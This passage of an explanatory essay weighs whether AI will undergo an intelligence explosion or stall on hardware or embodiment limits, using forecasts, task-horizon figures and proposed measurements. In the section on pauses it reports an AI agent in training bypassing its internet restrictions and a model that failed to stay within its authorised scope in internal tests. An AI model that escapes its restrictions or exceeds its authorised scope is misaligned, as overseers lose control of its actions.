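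If such a burst made software ten times more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and then stalled, AI would gain about 15 ECI points, or one year of ordinary progress. A thousandfold gain would equal three years of progress. Whether either gain would take AI past human researchers depends on how close AI was to their level when the burst began.

AI could also become superhuman in software while physical work changed slowly. Naam expects this in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics and parts of coding. Cunningham and colleagues explain how it could happen even if the self-improvement loop sustains itself. The loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, while economic effects depend on "broad" capabilities, which may respond much less to better algorithms. A country could therefore have very advanced AI laboratories but fairly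 ordinary productivity figures.

Steady growth without an explosion could still take AI past people. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's guest post, wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not it explodes in 2027. Naam's own, unflattering figures allow for this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that AI at OpenAI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success. Reaching tasks of a full working year takes 13 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that happens in early 2031, and at a year per doubling, in 2039. (Even an AI that could do such tasks might lack other human abilities.)

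The latest survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is closer to this kind of future, or to an even slower one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Slow progress in robotics cannot explain the late date, because the definition leaves out physical occupations. The panel answered in April and May, before METR reported on Anthropic.

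### Measurements on which the views differ

Each row of the table gives a measurement that someone could make in the next few years. The cells also show where an argument does not bear on the measurement.

| Measurement | Explosion view | Hardware-limits view | Embodied view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of the length of research tasks AI completes alone | Gets shorter | Gets longer as compute growth slows | Gets shorter only where software can check the result |
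| ECI points gained per year once training compute grows 2.5-fold or less | Above 15 | 13 or fewer, and falling | No prediction |
| Pace of progress when AI leads most research instead of a quarter | Rises steeply | Barely rises | Rises for checkable goals |
| Gap in ability between the leading developer and its rivals | Widens | Narrows | No prediction |
| New data a robot needs for an unfamiliar body | Keeps falling, even for hands | No prediction | Stays high, above all where touch matters |
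| Loss of score on unfamiliar tasks without a tailored harness | Shrinks | No prediction | Persists |

The first measurement already separates the near-term forecasts. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. As he notes, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so the growth rate matters more than today's level. If a superhuman researcher must be able to complete a week's work alone, the horizon would have to double every two months to get there from 16 minutes by the end of 2027. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

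That is evidence against a superhuman researcher in 2027, though staff may be giving the models harder work as they improve. An outsider could correct for this if a company gave each new model the same sample of old research tasks.

To interpret the third measurement, one has to know how much help is needed just to keep a faster pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in four steps:

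1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed by now is perhaps tenfold.
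4. It keeps rising, because each further improvement is harder to find.

The second step assumes that thinking can replace experiments fairly well (σ = 1). If it can't, even more labour is needed. The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees report, but those reports are weak evidence.

The last step implies that if AI's help stayed at tenfold through 2027, progress would drift back towards its old pace. So if Anthropic were still progressing at twice the old pace at the end of 2027, with compute growing no faster than before, AI's help would have to have grown. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it ignores any new bottleneck.

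Companies could make the test much easier by publishing what Cunningham and colleagues ask for: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If AI's share rose from a quarter to three quarters while algorithms improved no faster, a chip shortage would be a likely explanation.

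Google DeepMind's small model currently needs a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Adapting to a five-fingered hand with a sense of touch would be a harder test, especially if an outside laboratory ran it and reported the hours of data needed to reach a fixed success rate. Success with 200 examples would greatly weaken Brooks's argument about touch, but if each new hand needed thousands of hours, there would be much less reason to hope that general skill transfers with little new data.

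GPT-6 Astra lost 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort when it used the standard harness. If a later model wrote its own memory system during the test, that would count against the embodied view, because the model would have built the surroundings it needed. The embodied view would gain support if a model scored well only after engineers had prepared a new harness for each kind of task.

### Results that would settle little

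Some of the most striking news will do little to tell the three views apart. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, but all three views allow for that. A superhuman result in one field shows only how good AI is in that field, as with chess, where computers have beaten people for decades.

Wide use of AI would not tell the two views apart either. Dettmers expects companies to adopt AI even if models stop improving, while supporters of an intelligence explosion expect adoption because models keep improving. A rising share of code written by AI is also ambiguous unless research speeds up too.

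### Pauses, hidden models and other complications

A slowdown in 2027 would not necessarily show a physical limit, because AI companies have begun to slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

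OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that it matches Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so the pauses did not keep OpenAI from the public frontier for long. But someone reading the record could mistake the gap they left for a plateau and the jump that followed for an intelligence explosion.

A longer slowdown is possible. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary one, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A slowdown would leave the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues untested, because they apply only if development runs as fast as is technically feasible. The best evidence would come after a pause ended. If progress per month of training returned to its old rate, the pause would explain the slower progress. If it stayed low even though companies had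 restarted training and bought more chips, the hardware-limits view would gain support.

Unreleased models distort the trend in another way. Suppose a company's models gain 15 ECI points a year and it releases each one six months after training. If it cuts the delay to three months over the course of a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in 12, or almost 19 points, though research has not sped up. If the delay grows from three months to six, the public sees only about 11. Plotting models by the date they finished training removes this error, but outsiders rarely know that date.

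Benchmarks also run out of hard questions, which makes continued progress look like a plateau. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed a measure without a maximum score, the perplexity of its base models (models before the later stages of training). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. It would show whether a model predicts text better, but it misses gains from later training and from tools, and predicting text better doesn't always make a model more useful for research.

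Even a real acceleration can have causes other than self-improvement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not increases in staff, data or compute for experiments. Burtsev shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. Generous spending can produce fast progress without a strong loop, and progress may look ordinary for some time after a loop becomes self-amplifying.

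The loop may also run between companies. Suppose each 1% improvement at either of two companies leads to a further 0.6% there and 0.5% at its rival, which copies its ideas and hires its staff. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but if both improve by 1%, each then gains 1.1%, then 1.21%, and the gains keep growing. A study of either company's internal loop would show that it was too weak to sustain itself, even while the industry as a whole was accelerating.
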